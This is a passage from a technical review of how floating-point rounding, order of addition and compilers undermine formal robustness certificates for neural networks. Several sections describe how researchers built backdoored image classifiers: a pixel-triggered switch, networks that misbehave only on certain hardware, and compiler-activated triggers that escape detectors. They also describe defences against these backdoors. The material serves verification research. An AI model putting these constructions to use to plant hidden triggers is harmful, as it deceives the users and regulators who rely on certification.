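They then used the neuron as a switch in an MNIST classifier. The switch turns on when the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so ordinary tests never turn the switch on. When it is on, the network adds one to its answer, calling a seven an eight and a nine a zero. MIPVerify reported that an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.1 would cause errors on 4.38% of the test images, the same as for the original network. The true figure was 100%, because the attacker could turn the switch on in any image by brightening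 that one pixel.

This failure differs from the one in the (x + 1) − x example because the backdoor also works in exact arithmetic. MIPVerify was therefore wrong about the theoretical model, and better arithmetic inside the verifier would have exposed the backdoor. Szász and colleagues note that sound verifiers that propagate bounds do not have this weakness. Jia and Rinard's cases are harder to classify. Their misclassified inputs prove that MIPVerify lacks practical soundness, but the images lay so close to the edge that some certificates may also have been false in exact arithmetic.

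Zombori and colleagues argue that verification should cover the network as a machine computes it, in floating-point arithmetic and with the additions done in any order the machine might use. In their view, making the verifier more precise would not solve the problem, because the network that runs is itself imprecise, and even an ideal verifier for the theoretical model would be verifying the wrong thing.

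### When interval bounds cover the machine

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity stated this complaint as formal propositions. They started with interval arithmetic, the simplest way to carry ranges through a network. If one number lies between a and b, and another between c and d, then their sum lies between a + c and b + d. If the verifier rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, the computed range always contains the exact sum, so the method is theoretically sound whatever order the verifier adds in.

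Interval analysis is also practically sound if the verifier uses the same precision and the same order of addition as the deployed machine, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. If x is at most b and y is at most d, then the machine's rounded value of x + y is at most the rounded value of b + d. The same holds for lower bounds and for multiplication by a weight. So if the verifier's interval contains the machine's running total before a step, the updated interval contains the new total after it. Repeating this for every step shows that the final interval contains the machine's output.

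If the verifier adds in a different order, the argument fails at the first step where the two calculations differ, because the verifier has not bounded the machine's running total at that step. Szász and colleagues prove that the machine's output can then fall outside the interval. Their example is a neuron that adds 512 ones, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴. The exact total is 512. The table compares two orders of addition.

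| Order of addition | 32-bit machine | 64-bit machine | 32-bit interval, rounded outwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴ | 512 | 512 | 512 to 512 |
| 2²⁴, then the ones one at a time, then −2²⁴ | 0 | 512 | 0 to 1,024 |

In the second row, the 32-bit machine loses each 1 because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so it outputs 0. A verifier that adds in the same order gets a wide interval that contains both the exact total and the machine's answer. A verifier that adds the ones first gets a total of exactly 512. Every step of its calculation is correct and its bound is tight for the theoretical model, but that bound excludes the machine's output.

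Using 64-bit numbers in the verifier makes this worse. The verifier then gets 512 in either order, so its result doesn't reveal that a 32-bit machine could get something else. The extra precision moves the verifier's arithmetic away from the machine's and towards the theoretical model's, even though extra precision normally makes a calculation more trustworthy.

Many verifiers don't follow the network's order of operations, even when it is known. To get tighter bounds than plain intervals give, they express a neuron's value as a formula in terms of earlier layers and combine the coefficients. Jia and Rinard describe how verifiers such as CROWN merge the weights of neighbouring layers this way when the units between them are always active. The merged calculation is equivalent in real arithmetic, but it contains sums that the running network never performs, so the step-by-step argument no longer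 applies.

### Why an unknown order is hard to handle

If the order is unknown, a verifier could try to find the smallest and largest totals that any order can produce. Four terms can be added in 15 different ways, not counting swaps of the two numbers in an addition. Ten terms can be added in 34,459,425 ways, and the 64 products in the digit classifier in more than 10¹⁰⁰, which is too many to check.

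Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the extreme order is NP-hard, which would mean that no known method is fast in every case. The conjecture is plausible because, when terms have mixed signs, the total can depend on which groups cancel before rounding destroys them, and finding a group of numbers that cancels exactly is NP-hard. Finding the order with the smallest worst-case error is also NP-hard when the signs are mixed.

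Deciding robustness for the theoretical model is NP-complete because of how a network's units interact over a region of inputs. The model's exact output for a single input is easy to compute. If the conjecture is right, the deployed problem is hard even for one neuron and one fixed input. A verifier can avoid the search by using a looser bound that holds for every order, but it will certify fewer inputs.

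Verification would be simpler if the order of additions were known. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX format does not record it, so a verifier that reads an ONNX file has to assume one. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes how some researchers instead write the network as a C program and verify that. According to *TAO* (2025), a tool called FPRev can measure the order in which a given combination of software and hardware adds. An interval verifier could use the measured order to give practically sound bounds for that combination, but the bounds could fail if a library update changed the order.

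### A network that behaves differently on another machine

The neuron with 512 ones outputs 512 on one machine and 0 on another, so an attacker can also use it to turn a backdoor on or off. Zombori and colleagues' backdoor needed a particular pixel in the image, but here the machine is the trigger, and the input can be normal.

Szász and colleagues built such a switch into an MNIST classifier. With the same weights and test images, the network classified 98.11% of the images correctly in one environment and 0.11% in another. Random guessing would get about 10% right, so noise alone doesn't explain the second result. The hidden part of the network caused it to misclassify almost every image.

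A developer could test this network thoroughly in the first environment and find nothing wrong. On the second machine, where the network will run, a single ordinary test image would probably reveal the backdoor, which is nearly impossible to find by testing anywhere else. Compilers add to the difficulty because they can change the order of operations after testing.

The researchers then ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on networks with switches of this kind. One test used a switch that responds to precision, and others used switches that respond to the order of addition. All ten configurations failed both the precision test and the hardest order test, each time missing behaviour that the network would show in some environment.

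How much this proves depends on which environments a certificate is supposed to cover. Soundness is a claim about every case, so a single counterexample refutes it. The precision test supplies a realistic one, because machines that use 32-bit and 64-bit numbers are both common. The hardest order test is less clear, because none of the environments that Szász and colleagues tried added numbers in the order needed to trigger that switch. The failure is real if a certificate is supposed to hold for any order, even though no known machine uses this one. If a certificate only has to hold on machines that people actually use, the test shows that the verifiers' method doesn't rule out the failure, but not that any user would encounter it.

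The results also don't show that the verifiers fail to do what their developers claim. A verifier whose developers claim only theoretical soundness can miss the switch and still be correct about the theoretical model. Someone who takes its certificate to apply to the deployed model is making a mistake.

### Networks nobody has tampered with

All of the most dramatic failures involve networks that somebody built to deceive. An ordinary training procedure is very unlikely to produce a neuron with two enormous weights that cancel exactly and a small signal between them. For an ordinary network, what matters is the slack in the certificate, meaning the lead that the verifier proves the correct class keeps throughout the region. If the smallest proven lead is s, and rounding changes the lead by at most e anywhere in the region, then

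lead on the deployed machine ≥ s − e,

and the certificate still holds for the machine whenever s is greater than e. In the example of the "seven" and the "one", a lead of 0.1 remained after the worst change. The largest lead that Jia and Rinard's search managed to overcome was 0.00032. That figure comes from other networks, so it is only a guide to scale, but it suggests that rounding would have to be hundreds of times larger to threaten the "seven".

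In an experiment run for another purpose, Zombori and colleagues changed every weight of their original MNIST network at random by up to one part in a million, and the verifier's result stayed the same for every test image. With changes of up to one part in a thousand, the share of images open to attack went from 4.38% to 4.37%. Rounding errors in a sum of products have the same effect as small changes to the weights, so a network that tolerates such changes should usually tolerate rounding errors too. A guarantee has to cover the worst case, however, and they tested only random changes to a single small network. Still, their result agrees with *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), in which a search on three naturally trained networks refuted no certificate for an ordinary test image at the usual distances.

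A user can therefore reasonably treat a certificate with ample slack, for a normally trained 32-bit network, as good evidence about the deployed model. This evidence is partly empirical, because the proof establishes the lead in exact arithmetic, while experience with similar networks suggests that rounding is too small to overturn it. A certificate that reports only "true" doesn't show how much slack there was, so the user should ask for the amount. She should be more careful with a complete verifier, which may certify a lead close to zero, and with low-precision formats such as bfloat16, whose rounding errors are about 65,000 times larger than those of 32-bit numbers.

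To turn this evidence into proof, an engineer needs a bound on e for the machines she intends to use. An arbitrary safety margin is not enough. Suppose she verifies robustness to pixel changes of up to 0.1 but promises it only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this kind of patch because nothing guarantees that the gap covers the rounding errors, and an attacker who controls the network can scale its scores at will.

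Anyone relying on the proof also needs some reason to believe that nobody has tampered with the network, which a certificate for the theoretical model cannot provide. A hospital that trained its own classifier can rely on its training records, but a regulator who receives weights from a company seeking approval has no such evidence. Zombori and colleagues had the regulator's situation in mind when they warned that an unsafe network could pass certification.

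They suggest a defence against their own attack. Before verifying a network, the examiner changes every weight at random by about one part in a billion. The two enormous weights then no longer cancel, so the switch either stays off permanently or becomes visible to the verifier. When the switch still worked after this change, the verifier detected the backdoor on 98.3% of the test images. The examiner can also approve the changed network instead of the original, so that a switch disabled by the change stays disabled.

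The defence would need larger changes to the weights to work against the switch with 512 ones. A change of one part in a million moves a weight of 2²⁴ by about 17, so outputs near 512 and near 0 remain easy to tell apart. A change of one part in a thousand moves it by up to 16,777, which would usually hide the difference. The ordinary MNIST network tolerated changes of that size. But an attacker who knows how large the changes will be can design a stronger signal, and Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

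Jia and Rinard's more durable suggestion is that developers of sound verifiers should state what their results require of the implementation. For the "seven", the statement might specify 32-bit arithmetic, rounding to the nearest number, and a particular order for adding the 64 products. The user could then check her machine against these conditions. If an update replaced the routine that does the adding, she would know that the certificate no longer applies.

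## Which proofs survive floating-point execution on an unspecified machine?

The order of addition is often the hardest of these conditions to check, because most numerical libraries don't document it. An engineer can avoid the condition by finding a bound on the rounding error that holds for every order. Any certificate with more slack than this bound then holds on every machine that rounds correctly.

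### One bound for every order of addition

A neuron adds n products, p₁ to pₙ, each a weight times an input. Rounding multiplies each product by a factor of 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most the unit roundoff u. Each addition also rounds its result, which multiplies every product in that subtotal by another such factor. Adding n numbers takes n − 1 additions in any order, so no product passes through more than n − 1 of them. Counting its own rounding, each product collects at most n factors, so

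computed total = p₁(1 + θ₁) + … + pₙ(1 + θₙ), with |θⱼ| ≤ (1 + u)ⁿ − 1.

If nu is less than 1, then (1 + u)ⁿ is at most 1/(1 − nu). Subtracting the exact total gives the standard bound:

error ≤ nu/(1 − nu) × (|p₁| + … + |pₙ|).

The order affects only how many factors each product collects. If a machine adds from left to right, the first product collects n factors and the last only two. If it adds the products in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, each of 1,000 products passes through at most 10 additions, and the bound becomes about 90 times smaller. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, made the compiler for Triton, a language for GPU programs, follow this balanced order. Of 27 test programs, 19 ran within 10% of the speed they reached when the order was unrestricted.

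The bound assumes that every multiplication and addition rounds correctly and that no result overflows, meaning exceeds the largest number in the format. Products extremely close to zero need a small extra term, because numbers there have fewer significant bits. For 32-bit numbers, Murray puts this term at about 2⁻¹⁵⁰ per product. Many chips have a fused multiply-add instruction, which multiplies and adds with one rounding instead of two. The bound still holds for this instruction, because fewer roundings mean fewer error factors.

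Suppose a score is the sum of 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 50. In 32-bit arithmetic, nu (the number of terms times the unit roundoff) is about 0.00006, so the error is at most about 0.003. A margin is the difference between two such scores, so rounding can change it by at most about 0.006. A margin of 0.5 stays positive on any machine that meets the assumptions, but a margin of 0.001 may not. For a robustness certificate, the 50 must be an upper limit over the whole region of inputs, not just the value for the original image.

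The digit classifier adds only 65 numbers for each score, the 64 products and the offset. In the earlier example, "seven" still led by 0.1 after the worst change to the pixels. Rounding could remove that lead only if the absolute values of the numbers in a score added up to about 12,900. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the weights would need an average size of about 200. If a user looks at the weights and sees that they are smaller than that, the certificate for the "seven" is also a proof about the deployed model.

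The same calculation fails for a machine that adds in bfloat16. Its unit roundoff is 1/256, so with 1,000 products nu is about 3.9 and the formula's denominator is negative. The factor (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 still gives a true bound, but it allows an error of about 2,400 when the products' absolute values add up to 50. Large errors do occur in this format. If a machine adds 1,000 ones one at a time, the sum never gets past 256, because bfloat16 cannot represent 257 and rounds it down to 256. Many accelerators avoid this by multiplying 16-bit numbers but adding the products in 32 bits.

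The bound also shows how large the rounding error can be in the neuron that Szász and colleagues used against interval verifiers. That neuron adds 512 ones, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴. Multiplying by 1 is exact, so only the 513 additions can round. The absolute values add up to about 33.6 million, and the bound allows an error of about 1,026. The exact total is 512, so the machine's total could lie anywhere between about −514 and 1,538. Because this range includes 0, a verifier that used the bound would be correct not to certify that the output is never 0.

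### False certificates from a verified certifier

In a deeper network, each layer passes its rounding errors to the next. Murray worked out how to track these errors for Lipschitz-based certification, which finds a number L such that the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance between two inputs. Distance is Euclidean, with each pixel as one coordinate. If the margin at an image is greater than L × ε, every image within distance ε has the same class. L is calculated from the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can increase the length of a vector.

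Murray had earlier built and formally verified a certifier of this kind with James Tobler and Hira Taqdees Syeda. It calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic never rounds, but its correctness proof assumes that the network also runs in exact arithmetic. L, the estimate of a network's sensitivity, is usually too high, and the excess might also cover the network's rounding errors.

Murray searched for counterexamples to the certificates on three networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR10 and Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. The search changed a test image until the network put it in another class, then repeatedly halved the step back until it found two nearly identical images on either side of the boundary. It found false certificates for all three networks, but only for distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The search mentioned earlier, which used the usual distances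 of 0.141 to 0.3, found no false certificates.

The result changed when Murray added one million to every neuron in the digit network's last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and L stays the same because adding a constant doesn't make a network more sensitive. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, and the output layer now adds huge values before they cancel. Rounding errors in the scores grew about a million times larger.

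The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the certified distance of 0.3 that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the clothing and photograph networks led to 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the images certified. The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples.

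Like the earlier backdoors, this attack requires control of the weights, but it shows that verifying the certifier is not enough. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish the original network from the altered one, because under that assumption both have the same L and nearly the same margins.

### A certificate that allows for rounding

The network as a machine runs it has no value of L of its own, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the L of the theoretical model and separately bounds how far the machine's values can be from the exact ones. Let Dₖ be a limit on that distance after layer k. The input is exact, so D₀ = 0, and for each later layer

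Dₖ = αₖDₖ₋₁ + βₖ.

Here αₖ is the most that layer k can amplify an incoming error, which is slightly more than the layer's spectral norm. The term βₖ is an upper limit on the rounding error that the layer adds, derived from the standard bound for sums of products. The certifier also checks at each layer that nothing can overflow, since the bound would otherwise not apply.

The image passes if, against every rival class,

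machine's margin − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ is the most that rounding could have changed the margin at the original image. E₂ is the corresponding limit for any image within distance ε. Subtracting E₁ from the machine's margin at the original image gives a lower limit on the exact margin there. Moving to another image within distance ε reduces the exact margin by at most L × ε, so subtracting L × ε and E₂ from that lower limit gives a lower limit on the margin that a machine computes for the other image.

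A developer can measure the margin on her laptop, use E₁ to relate it to the theoretical model, and then use E₂ to extend the result to a different machine that meets the assumptions. A single certificate can therefore cover machines she has never used.

These limits are based on the worst case at every layer, so they can be much larger than the actual errors. A developer can tighten them before deployment by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic, which has a much smaller error bound. The developer measures how far the 32-bit values are from the 64-bit ones at the original image, and replaces the worst-case sizes of the neurons' values with measured sizes. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each method certified and the network classified correctly. Its last two columns are for ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zürich. The EMNIST networks recognise handwritten characters,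 and the HIGGS network classifies particle collisions.

| Network | Murray: exact arithmetic | Murray: 32-bit | Murray: 32-bit with measurements | ERAN: exact arithmetic | ERAN: 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
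| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |
| HIGGS | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 | not run | not run |

Allowing for rounding reduces the share of inputs that Murray's method certifies by at most a few percentage points, except on CIFAR10. The CIFAR10 network has the same hidden layers as the 62-class EMNIST network, so its size does not explain the larger loss. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and a CIFAR10 image is about 207 times as large as the distance to be certified, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. The loss also rose with width, from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points as Murray widened the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer, although it stayed at 1.4 points or less when measurements were used.

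The new check rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches, and it certified nothing for the altered networks at the usual distances. It also certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

Murray knew of only one other public verifier, ERAN, that allows for rounding and runs on networks of this size. In its standard 32-bit mode, ERAN certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks, largely because it did its own calculations in 32 bits. The last column shows results from a more generous version that Murray made, which calculates in 64 bits and undercounts the network's rounding errors. Even this version lost most of its certificates on three networks. It took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a GPU, compared with 2 to 16 for Murray's certifier on a laptop.

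The comparison is slightly uneven. ERAN had an easier task because it had to cover a smaller region around each image, but the networks' training was designed for Lipschitz-based certification, which favours Murray's method. ERAN's developers claim that their GPU code covers any order of addition, and Murray assumes this is true. But the code implements the DeepPoly method, and Szász and colleagues found that DeepPoly failed their hardest test of addition order.

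### What Murray's theorem covers

Murray proved the theorems in Rocq, a proof checker formerly called Coq. The proofs assume ten standard facts about spectral norms and some of Rocq's usual axioms. But the certifier that produced the results is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Its exact-arithmetic part gives the same results as the earlier verified certifier on the three image networks, and Murray audited the rest.

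Murray used AI tools to write both the proofs and the Python program. This matters little for the proofs, because Rocq checks every step and Murray checked that the definitions and theorems mean what they should. But a mistake in the program could go unnoticed and produce a false certificate.

The pen-and-paper theorem allows the machine to add a neuron's products in any order because it uses the standard bound, but the Rocq proof covers only addition from left to right. Any other order relies on the argument about counting factors, which is short and well established but not part of the checked proof.

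The theorem also assumes that the machine adds a neuron's offset after summing the products. A compiler that merges the multiplication and the offset might instead start the running total at the offset. The offset would then pass through up to n additions, and its rounding error could be about n times what Murray's formula allows. This does not affect the three original image networks, which have no offsets, but it could greatly affect the altered ones.

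Murray leaves to future work fused operators, which combine several steps of the network into one routine, and routines written for particular chips. The theorem requires activation functions that a machine can compute without rounding, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This excludes smooth functions such as the sigmoid. The theorem also does not yet cover residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are standard in language models. Murray expects each of these cases to add one more term to the bound.

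### Verifying the code itself

An engineer can also verify one particular program down to the last bit, instead of allowing for every order of operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* shows why this level of detail can matter, using the activation function x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, the function always increases with x. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 when x is 15 but about 0.93749994 when x is 15.000003. A proof that assumes the function never decreases would therefore be wrong for 32-bit execution.

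The paper tested eight leading software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, for which the right answers were known in advance. On average, the verifiers were right on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest, so roughly one in five of the verdicts they reached was wrong. The tools have improved since an earlier version of the benchmark, but at that error rate a verdict of "safe" is weak evidence, even though the method is more faithful to the machine than any other.

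Bit-level verification also has a narrow scope, because the proof applies only if the compiler keeps the C program's order of addition. The C standard also lets each math library compute functions such as tanh in its own way. The researchers supplied explicit code for these functions, but it hardly improved the results.

Mixed-integer methods describe the network with linear constraints and use whole-number variables to record which neurons are active. According to Murray, a 2024 verifier called FMIPVerify extends this approach to floating-point networks by replacing rounded results with intervals of real numbers. Its tests used images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's. Searching through combinations of active neurons can settle cases that a single value of L cannot, but the search grows quickly with the size of the network.

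### Networks that add integers

Engineers often quantise a network, which means storing its weights and neuron values as small integers with a common scale. *Rethinking floating point for deep learning* (2018) notes that integer addition gives the same total in any order unless it overflows, and that accelerators typically add in 32 bits. An 8-bit integer lies between −128 and 127, so the product of two has a magnitude of at most 2¹⁴. The largest 32-bit integer is 2³¹ − 1, so a neuron can add 131,071 products without overflow. The widest layer in Murray's experiments needed 3,072 products per neuron.

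After each layer, the machine scales the totals back to 8 bits, which involves rounding. If two machines scale, round and compute activation functions the same way, their outputs are identical in every bit, so a proof about the integer network applies to both. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which uses integers with a fixed scale, as a possible route to practical soundness.

The quantised integer network is a different function from the original, so developers have to test its accuracy again, and a certificate for the original does not automatically apply to it. Quantising removes the difficulty of an unknown order of operations, but verification is still hard in the worst case, as it already is for networks in exact arithmetic. For inputs of 0 or 1, a neuron that computes max(0, x + y − 1) acts as a logical AND, and 1 − x acts as NOT, so integer networks can represent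 any logical formula. Deciding whether the output can ever be 1 then means deciding whether the formula can be true, which is an NP-complete problem. With a fixed number of bits, verification is no harder than that, because anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network once.

Floating-point networks can also give results that don't depend on the order of addition if the machine doesn't round intermediate sums, as in *CertiSum*. According to Yang and colleagues, a 4,288-bit accumulator can hold any sum of products of 64-bit numbers exactly. Another method, the Ozaki scheme, splits each number into 8-bit integers that a GPU can multiply exactly. Both take several times as much work as ordinary arithmetic. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations*, say that industry rarely uses order-independent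 methods because they are inefficient.

### What accelerators do instead

The standard bound assumes that a machine adds two numbers at a time and rounds each result correctly. NVIDIA's tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in a single instruction, usually don't work this way. Xie and colleagues describe how such units line up a group of products by scale, cut off the bits that don't fit, and add what is left. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) modelled three generations of tensor cores and found that the order of addition within a group doesn't affect the result. Tests in *Hawkeye* (2026) suggested that a tensor core adds 16 products in two stages, with the running total and the first eight products in one group.

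Yang and colleagues instead assume that each instruction adds its products exactly and rounds once, and they report that all their measurements agree with this. The researchers may be describing different chips. Comparing two programs on the same chip can't easily settle the question, because programs that use the same instruction will agree however that instruction adds and rounds.

Cutting off bits can cause twice the error of rounding to the nearest number. If two large products in a group cancel, the lost bits can be larger than the remaining total, so the formula for a single rounded addition does not describe these units. A bound of the same general form is still possible, because the lost bits are always small compared with the largest product in the group. Its constant depends on how many bits the unit keeps, which the manufacturer may not disclose. Murray says researchers have already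 analysed the errors of this kind of hardware, but adding the analysis to the certifier remains future work.

Some software also replaces extremely small results with zero, which is called flushing to zero. Murray found that TensorFlow does this in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and offers no supported way to turn it off, so the experiments used another program. Murray's method can be extended on paper to allow for flushing by adding a term for each operation, but this extension is not part of the Rocq proof. The term is about 2⁻¹²⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic, which is negligible, but 2⁻¹⁴ (about 0.00006) in 16-bit arithmetic, which is large enough to matter.

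FPRev, Xie and colleagues' tool for measuring an undocumented order of addition, uses the same effect that made the 512 ones disappear. To learn how a machine adds four numbers, an engineer can give it M, 1, −M and 1, where M is so large that adding 1 doesn't change it. A machine that adds from left to right loses the first 1, cancels M against −M, adds the last 1 and returns 1. A machine that adds the first pair, then the last pair, then the two subtotals loses both ones and returns 0. In general, the output is the number of ones the machine adds after M and −M cancel. FPRev repeats the test with M and −M in different positions until it has worked out the full order.

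Xie and colleagues found that the ordinary sum in NumPy, a numerical library, added numbers in the same order on all the processors they tried. So did the ordinary sum in PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, on all their GPUs. The order in matrix multiplication, which networks depend on far more, varied with the hardware. *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (2026) reconstructed NumPy's order by hand on an Apple chip, checked that it gave identical bits, and used it to predict the size of the rounding errors. Yang and colleagues rebuilt the matrix multiplication of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed library, and matched it bit for bit on three kinds of GPU, leaving aside a bug they found in the library.

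FPRev assumes that the order of additions is fixed and does not depend on the numbers being added, so it cannot handle routines whose parallel threads add to a shared total. A measured order gives an interval verifier much tighter bounds than the any-order formula, but engineers have to repeat the measurement for each matrix size. Yang and colleagues say that a driver update can also change the order, even if the program stays the same. The any-order bound remains valid after such an update.

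The table lists the minimum assumptions about the machine that each kind of guarantee needs. Every guarantee also depends on the machine performing the operations in the network's graph, because rounding bounds don't cover a compiler that drops a term or a chip that returns a wrong number.

| Guarantee | Order of addition | Other assumptions about the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for the theoretical model only | Irrelevant | Exact real arithmetic, which floating-point machines do not provide |
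| Certificate with more slack than the standard rounding bound | Any | Known unit roundoff, correct rounding, no overflow |
| Murray's certificate, as argued on paper | Any for the products, with the offset last | Correct rounding, activation functions computed exactly |
| Murray's certificate, as proved in Rocq | Left to right, with the offset last | Correct rounding, activation functions computed exactly, no flushing to zero |
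| Interval bounds that follow the machine's calculation | Known for every matrix size, and fixed | Known precision and rounding rule |
| Bit-level proof about a C program | As written in the program | A compiler and mathematical library that behave as the verifier assumes |
| Proof about an 8-bit integer network | Any | Exact 32-bit integer addition, at most 131,071 products per sum, a known rounding rule between layers |
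| Proof about a floating-point network with exact sums | Any | An accumulator wide enough to avoid rounding, then one correct rounding |

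## How do compilers change what a network computes?

A compiler replaces the operations in a network's graph with faster ones that should have the same effect. Anyone relying on a certificate, or on tests of the original network, therefore needs to know what the compiler replaces and how often this changes the network's answer.

### From graph to machine code

*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of torch.compile, the compiler built into PyTorch. A front end reads the developer's Python program and records its operations as a graph. A back end then optimises the graph and translates it into C++ for CPUs or Triton for GPUs. Separate compilers turn that code into machine instructions, so an error in any of them can also change what the network computes.

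The compiler may rewrite the graph, for example by removing steps that have no effect or by calculating constants in advance. It may fuse neighbouring operations into one, which avoids writing an intermediate result to memory and reading it back. For each operation, it generates or selects a kernel, the routine that carries out the operation on a particular chip. It may also change the precision of some calculations if the chip handles another number format faster.

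Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, followed a fusion through TVM, a widely used compiler. Their two-step network multiplied its input by 0.1, added 0.3, subtracted 0.1 and divided by the square root of 1. TVM worked out the constants in advance:

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/1 → 0.1x + 0.2.

In exact arithmetic, both formulas give 0.4 when x is 2. A 32-bit machine that follows the original formula returns about 0.400000006, the closest 32-bit number to 0.4. If the compiler also calculates 0.3 − 0.1 in 32-bit arithmetic, it stores the result as about 0.200000018, and the compiled formula returns about 0.400000036, the next 32-bit number up. The output changes even though the compiler's algebra is correct.

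### Three kinds of equivalence

Chen and colleagues define three ways in which a compiled classifier can match the original:

- *Semantic equivalence* means that both give the same scores for every possible input.
- *Decision equivalence* means that both choose the same class for every possible input, even if the scores differ.
- *Observable decision equivalence* means that both choose the same class for every input in a finite sample.

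Each property implies the next, but not the reverse. Running the two versions side by side can establish only the last one.

In one study, researchers compiled three image classifiers with three compilers (torch.compile, TVM and ONNX Runtime) for an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. Compilation changed some scores in all 18 combinations, so no compiled classifier was semantically equivalent to its original. The largest change was below one in a million. Each compiled classifier assigned the same class as its original to all 100 randomly chosen test images.

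A hundred matching answers do not rule out that compilation changes a small share of a network's answers. If it changed the answer for 3% of images, a sample of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of missing every change. In a later experiment, Chen and colleagues compared six unmodified classifiers with their compiled versions on full test sets and found that compilation changed between 0% and 0.06% of the answers.

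The network with the lowest agreement classified only about 67% of its test images correctly. Its accuracy after compilation stayed between 67.12% and 67.14% in all six combinations of compiler and hardware. For this network, errors in the learned function were hundreds of times more common than changes due to compilation. This supports Duede's view that the computer contributes little to a network's unreliability, at least for ordinary images, normally trained classifiers and compilers that work properly.

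### Hidden triggers and near-ties

Even if the differences are small on average, an attacker can design a network to exploit them. Chen and colleagues made classifiers that behaved normally before compilation, even when an image carried a mark chosen by the attacker. Four backdoor detectors rated these classifiers about as normal as clean models. After compilation with official, unmodified compilers, the classifiers assigned between 96.6% and 100% of marked images to the attacker's chosen class, while still classifying unmarked images as before. As with the networks that detect their environment, the harmful behaviour appears only in deployment.

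Someone who downloads weights from a stranger therefore can't rule out a backdoor in the compiled network by inspecting the original. Testing the compiled version on ordinary images wouldn't reveal the trigger either. Further training reduced the attack's success on three of the networks from almost 100% to between 5% and 24%, which was still above the rate for clean models.

Chen and colleagues also looked for changed predictions in networks that nobody had tampered with. They took 100 of the most downloaded image models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. For each model, they adjusted ordinary photographs until the two highest scores were almost equal, then checked whether compilation changed the prediction. They then replaced more and more of the less important pixels with random values, keeping the rest fixed, for as long as compilation still changed the prediction in at least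 80% of trials. For 31 of the 100 models, they found a pattern of fixed pixels that met this threshold.

That figure is a proportion of models and does not measure how often a user's photograph would get a different answer. The search deliberately produced near-ties, which are inputs whose top two classes scored almost equally in the original network. For these inputs, there is usually little reason to think the uncompiled network's answer is better. An attacker who can alter the whole image gains little from the search, because they can often cause a misclassification without exploiting the compiler. The other 69 models are probably not immune, because practically every classifier has near-ties between classes.

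The finding matters more when someone needs the two versions to agree. An auditor who reruns a disputed decision on the uncompiled network may get a different answer, and a regulator who approved the uncompiled network has not strictly approved the compiled one. If a single medical scan produces a near-tie, a sensible response is to report that the network is undecided, whichever version runs.

### When a change becomes a miscompilation

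An engineer can distinguish a numerical change from a miscompilation by asking whether the compiled graph would still compute the same function in exact arithmetic. TVM's fusion preserves the function in this sense. Li and colleagues describe a miscompilation in which torch.compile mishandled a negative setting in an operation that places numbers along a diagonal. The compiler inserted a new dimension in the wrong position, an error that higher precision would not correct.

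Equality in exact arithmetic is too generous a test in some cases. Li and colleagues describe a function whose compiled code left out a special formula for one setting and used a general formula with larger rounding errors. The two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic, but PyTorch's developers treated the difference as a bug and fixed it. They also fixed a bug in which torch.compile gave a C++ compiler an option that let it rearrange floating-point calculations too freely. A useful specification therefore has to limit the size of numerical changes as well as require correct algebra.

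The any-order rounding bound limits the rounding error in a sum, whatever the order of the additions. If the compiler only reorders additions, a certificate with enough slack to cover that error still holds. Fusion that changes the weights requires another error term, which Murray's theorem doesn't yet include. A miscompilation can cause an error of any size, because the program may read the wrong number.

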